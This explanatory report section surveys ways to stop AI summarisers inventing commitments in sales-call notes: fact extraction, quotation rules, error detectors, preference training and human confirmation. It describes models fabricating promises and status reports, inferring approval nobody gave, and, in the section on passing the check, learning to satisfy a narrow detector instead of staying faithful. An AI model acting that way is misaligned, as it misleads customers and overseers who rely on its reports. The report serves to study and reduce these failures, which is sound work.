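A company can try to prevent an invented promise before the model writes the summary, correct it in the draft, train the model to avoid it, or catch it before it enters the customer record. In tests, extracting facts before writing the summary and training the model against a hallucination detector each reduced invented content considerably, but no test counted invented promises separately. Some of the cheapest rules, such as requiring a quotation for every promise, do not seem to have been tested in any published trial.

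### Extracting the facts first

A summariser that selects, condenses and rewords in one step can easily merge separate remarks. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, split the work into four stages. Their system, FRAME, uses GPT-4o for all of them:

1. The model lists facts from the transcript, each with just enough context to make sense alone. A further prompt checks them against the transcript and removes unsupported claims.
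2. The model labels each fact as a decision, action item, insight or piece of context, and scores its relevance from 1 to 10. About 40% of the facts remain.
3. It arranges the most relevant facts into an outline.
4. It writes the summary from the outline and the remaining facts, with an instruction to add nothing else. A reviewing prompt returns drafts that contain too many errors.

The researchers compared FRAME with a single GPT-4o prompt on 50 real meetings and 50 synthetic ones. A model judge rated each type of error on a five-point scale, where 5 is worst. With FRAME, the median hallucination score fell from 3 to 1 on the real meetings and from 4 to 1 on the synthetic ones. Median omission scores fell by the same amounts. The judge also ran on GPT-4o, so it may have missed some of the same errors as the summariser.

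The separate stages seem to matter. When Kirstein and colleagues merged some or all of them, the omission score rose to 4. Combining extraction with relevance scoring raised the hallucination score to 5. The check on extracted facts made less difference. Only 8 of 150 facts needed revision, and removing the check had no measurable effect with GPT-4o, though the check mattered more with weaker models. The full process takes more time and computation than a single prompt.

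For commitments, the main drawback may be a different kind of omission. FRAME's extraction prompt filters out hedged statements such as "Maybe we should...", so it would probably discard Dana's offer to look at pricing. The summary then couldn't overstate her offer, but its readers wouldn't know she had made one. The prompt also treats "OK" as filler, although B's "OK sure" confirmed the agreement about revising the proposal. A version for sales calls should keep tentative offers and label them as tentative.

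Tailoring a summary to a particular reader reintroduced some hallucination. On the real meetings, FRAME's median hallucination score was 3 when the model played the reader's role and 2 when it answered questions about the reader's needs before choosing facts.

### Requiring a quotation and allowing an empty field

A company can require every entry under "Action items" to quote the speaker and give a timestamp. A program can then reject any entry whose quotation isn't in the transcript. This costs little and doesn't depend on another model's judgement, but no published study seems to have tested it on meeting notes. The closest evidence is Usman's experiment, where GPT-5.5 invented a customer's mood when a form required one but never invented a quotation.

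A false entry can still include a genuine quotation. "Look at pricing" appears in Dana's call, but quoting only those words leaves out "might" and "if legal agrees". The rule should therefore require the whole sentence. It should also require the remark the speaker was answering, because Lena's offer to send "them" is unclear without Omar's request for the usage figures.

*PublicHearingBR* (2024) describes a related check for transcripts of Brazilian public hearings. For each opinion in a summary, software finds the four most relevant passages from the speaker credited with it, and a model checks whether the opinion follows from them. According to the paper, this can remove most hallucinations. The check should reject Dana's Friday deadline, since only Omar mentioned Friday. But it could also reject Lena's real promise, because her own words don't specify what she agreed to send.

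The software also has to identify which words are quotations. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* tells developers that they may need to correct the model when it copies a source's wording into a summary without marking it as a quotation. A separate field for the quotation would avoid this.

The template also has to allow "None" as an answer, both for the whole list and for details such as the due date. The evidence for this rule is better, though indirect. GPT-5 almost stopped inventing evidence about the old letter once it could report that there was none, although most of the smaller models in Usman's experiment ignored that option. Neither study measured how often a model answers "None" when a real commitment is hard to find. A company could measure this by running both versions of its template on the same calls.

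### Finding and correcting errors in the draft

*What's Wrong?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024) introduced QMSum Mistake, a dataset for testing whether a model can find errors in a finished summary. Five models, ranging from older summarisers to GPT-3.5, wrote its 200 summaries of meetings from the QMSum collection. People checked them for nine types of error and found at least one error in 169.

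GPT-4 Turbo then judged whether each summary contained each type of error. It did much better with a separate prompt for every type than with one prompt for all nine:

| Error | One prompt | Separate prompts | Always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 72.0% | 95.5% | 48.5% |
| Unclear reference or wrong speaker | 63.0% | 91.5% | 19.0% |
| Important topic missing | 81.5% | 90.0% | 81.0% |
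| Important detail missing | 82.2% | 84.5% | 79.0% |
| Hallucination | 59.0% | 72.0% | 62.0% |

*Accuracy for five of the nine error types, when GPT-4 Turbo explained its reasoning, from What's Wrong?*

Using a separate prompt for each of the nine error types worked well for detecting wrong speakers, which helps when checking who owns a task. Accuracy was lowest for hallucinations, only ten points above a program that always answers "yes". The published accuracies also imply that GPT-4 Turbo reported a hallucination in 14 of the 31 error-free summaries. Newer models probably do better, but nine prompts per summary still take more computing than one, and someone has to review the false alarms.

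In the correction step, another model rewrites the summary using the first model's explanations. Kirstein and colleagues found strong improvements in quality, which they measured as relevance, informativeness, conciseness and coherence. A summary could improve on all four measures and still contain a commitment that nobody made.

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, measured how correction affected hallucinations in discharge instructions that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote from hospital notes. Clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each summary found 29 hallucinations in the first drafts. When the model revised its own summaries without help, they found 31. When a detector marked the unsupported parts before each revision, they found 25 or 22, depending on the detector.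 Repeated detection and revision delays every summary.

### Training on corrected summaries

Seethakantha and colleagues also trained the model on the corrections, so that it wouldn't need to revise each new summary. For example, the model might write "Dana will send revised pricing by Friday" in its summary of Dana's call. A detector flags the sentence, and the model revises it to "Dana said she might be able to look at pricing if legal agrees". The detector checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until the detector flags nothing or the process reaches a fixed limit. The original and final versions then form a training pair, with the final version marked as preferred.

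The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred summary more likely relative to the rejected one. For a source x, a preferred summary y₊ and a rejected summary y₋, it reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y₊ | x) ÷ π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) ÷ π₀(y₋ | x)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the original. Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the faithful summary and halves that of the false one, the loss falls to about 0.22.

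The clinicians' counts separate statements with no support in the notes from statements that contradicted them:

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Training on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training with MedCAT | 7 | 8 | 15 |

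*Hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B's summaries, from Seethakantha and colleagues. MedCAT matches medical terms, and MedAlign is a set of error categories given to a model.*

Preference training roughly halved the hallucinations without making the summaries less fluent or relevant. It also halved them in a smaller Llama model, from 26 to 13, but in Gemma-3-4B they fell only from 15 to 13. The counts are small, and discharge instructions differ greatly from sales calls.

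Training on clinicians' own summaries nearly doubled the count, which fits the earlier suggestion that models learn to add unsupported details from their examples.

Preference training removed two thirds of the unsupported statements but none of the contradictions. Changing Dana's "might" to "will" contradicts what she said, so a model trained this way might stop inventing meetings with Omar's finance team but still overstate Dana's offer.

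Another way to make training pairs is to damage good summaries. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a study from the bank JPMorgan, replaced names and other specific details with false ones and reworded some sentences to add unsupported information. Preference training on these pairs raised a faithfulness score from 0.72 to 0.77 for a model with half a billion parameters. For a model with seven billion, the score rose from 0.95 to 0.96, and ordinary training on good summaries did equally well. The method is therefore most useful to a company that has to run a very small model, perhaps for privacy reasons.

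### Does the model learn to be faithful or to pass the check?

Preference pairs show a model which summary is better but not why. Lakara and colleagues found that heavily damaged summaries made poor training material. Their smallest model scored 0.77 when the damage was light, but only 0.71 when it was heavy. They suggest the model can learn the style of the good summaries instead of their faithfulness.

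A narrow detector creates a similar problem. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Entity Hallucination Index for Text Summarization* (2026) trains a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes summaries and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score compares named entities, such as people, companies and dates. The method improved the accuracy of entities in summaries of meetings. One part of the score measures invention:

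invented share = entities found in neither the source nor a human-written summary ÷ all entities in the summary

For "Dana will send revised pricing by Friday", the share of entities that don't occur in the call is zero, because both "Dana" and "Friday" do. "Dana might look at pricing" and "Dana will look at pricing" contain the same entity, so they would receive the same overall score. Training on this score therefore doesn't reward the model for keeping the hedge.

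The index's developers have since acknowledged that it is narrow. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, point out that a legal summary can reverse a contractual relationship while getting every name and amount right. Their new index adds scores for quantities and for relations, recorded as a subject, verb and object. That would help to distinguish "look at pricing" from "send pricing", but not "might look" from "will look", which have the same subject, verb and object.

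*MaxIM* (2026) gives a more general argument. Suppose training rewards a summary only for helping to predict whether Omar will renew. His budget problem might be enough to predict that, so summaries with and without an invented promise would get the same reward. The model could then fill the remaining space with whatever text it was already likely to produce.

The clinical study shows that training a model against a detector can teach it more than how to pass the detector, since clinicians who counted the remaining errors found about half as many. But the detector, MedCAT, looks for medical terms, so it could miss a false statement made from terms in the notes. That might explain why the contradictions remained, although revision with MedCAT left only one contradiction.

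Researchers are also changing where the reward comes from. *Features as Rewards* (2026) looks for signs of hallucination in the original model's activations, so the model being trained can't raise its score just by changing its own activations. *HARPO* (2026) trains the judge itself with reinforcement learning, which should help if the judge then misses fewer errors.

A company that trains its own summariser should have people check the summaries, or at least check them with a different detector from the one used in training. For commitments, it could also create pairs of examples that differ only in a hedge or condition. If the trained model still writes "will" for "might" on new calls, it hasn't learned the distinction.

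### What developers advise on final reports and approvals

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends telling an agent to check each claim in its final report against a tool result from the same session and to state what it hasn't verified. This "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports" in Anthropic's tests, even on tasks meant to provoke them, but the guide gives no figures. It also says that separate checking agents, which start without the earlier conversation, tend to do better than a model criticising its own work.

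Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to retest techniques measured on one model before using them on another. Anthropic's newer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, warns that Fable 5.2 sometimes stops before a long task is finished and suggests telling it to keep going. An agent with that instruction still needs permission to report that it couldn't finish, just as a form needs to allow empty fields, because without that option the model may make something up.

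Anthropic advises having Fable 5 pause to check with the user only for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, or information that only the user can provide. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends that the model finish its preparation before asking, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result". Dana would then approve the exact message to Omar, where she could see the false deadline, rather than a vague task such as "follow up on pricing".

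However, OpenAI's suggested prompt lets the model proceed without explicit permission if earlier instructions strongly imply it. That is reasonable for routine work, but the model can infer approval that nobody gave. A company could require explicit approval for prices and contract terms, but waiting for answers would cause some of the delay that both developers are trying to reduce.

Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5.1 what its summaries should preserve, so that compaction doesn't lose an approval rule. Wang and colleagues had much better results storing such rules outside the summary. Source-Judged Compaction can remove invented next steps, but it can't restore a missing instruction.

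### Asking the person who made the promise

Before a commitment enters the customer record, the software can ask the person named in the summary to confirm it. No published trial seems to have measured how many false promises this catches. The request should come soon after the call and show the speaker's words before the summary's version, because a false summary can distort what people remember. A request that says only "Confirm: send revised pricing by Friday" could lead someone to accept a promise they never made.

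The person who supposedly gave an approval should confirm it, so "Legal has agreed" would need confirmation from the legal team. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a similar check for software projects. The check counts the approvals of a proposed code change, compares them with a written policy, and reports who still has to approve.

Confirming commitments may take little staff time. Suppose a company produces 10,000 summaries a month with two commitments each, and each confirmation takes 15 seconds. That is about 83 hours a month, or $3,300 at $40 an hour. If missed promises would otherwise cost the company about $52,000 a month, as in the earlier invented example, confirmation would pay for itself by preventing about 6% of that loss. But staff who receive too many requests may start accepting them without reading them. The company could limit requests to prices, deadlines and contract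 terms, and mark other commitments as unconfirmed.

Each entry should also link to the relevant part of the transcript and recording. Few people follow such links, so the quotation should appear beside the entry too. The link is more useful in a dispute, but it requires the company to keep the recording, which creates a privacy risk.

### The safeguards applied to Dana's call

The table shows which errors each safeguard would probably catch in a summary of Dana's call. These are predictions based on how the safeguards work, not test results.

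| Safeguard | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts first | "Dana will send revised pricing by Friday" | Dana's tentative offer, which may disappear |
| Whole-sentence quotation | A meeting that nobody offered to arrange | "Will" in place of "might", unless someone compares the entry with the quotation |
| Optional fields | A due date added to fill a blank | A real remark turned into a firmer promise |
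| Separate error checks | Lena's task assigned to Dana | Some invented promises and lost hedges |
| Preference training | Additions with no basis in the call | A dropped "if legal agrees" |
| Confirmation by Dana | False promises in her name | False approvals by legal, and promises missing from the summary |

A company with a limited budget could start with optional fields and whole-sentence quotations, which need only a new template and a text search. It could then add confirmation for the most expensive promises. Training makes more sense for a vendor that can spread the cost over many customers.

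None of the automatic checks would help if the speech recogniser had missed the word "might". The transcript would read "I'll be able to look at pricing if legal agrees", and a summary that reported a firm promise with that condition would match it. Dana might notice the error when asked to confirm, but otherwise someone would have to listen to the recording to catch it.
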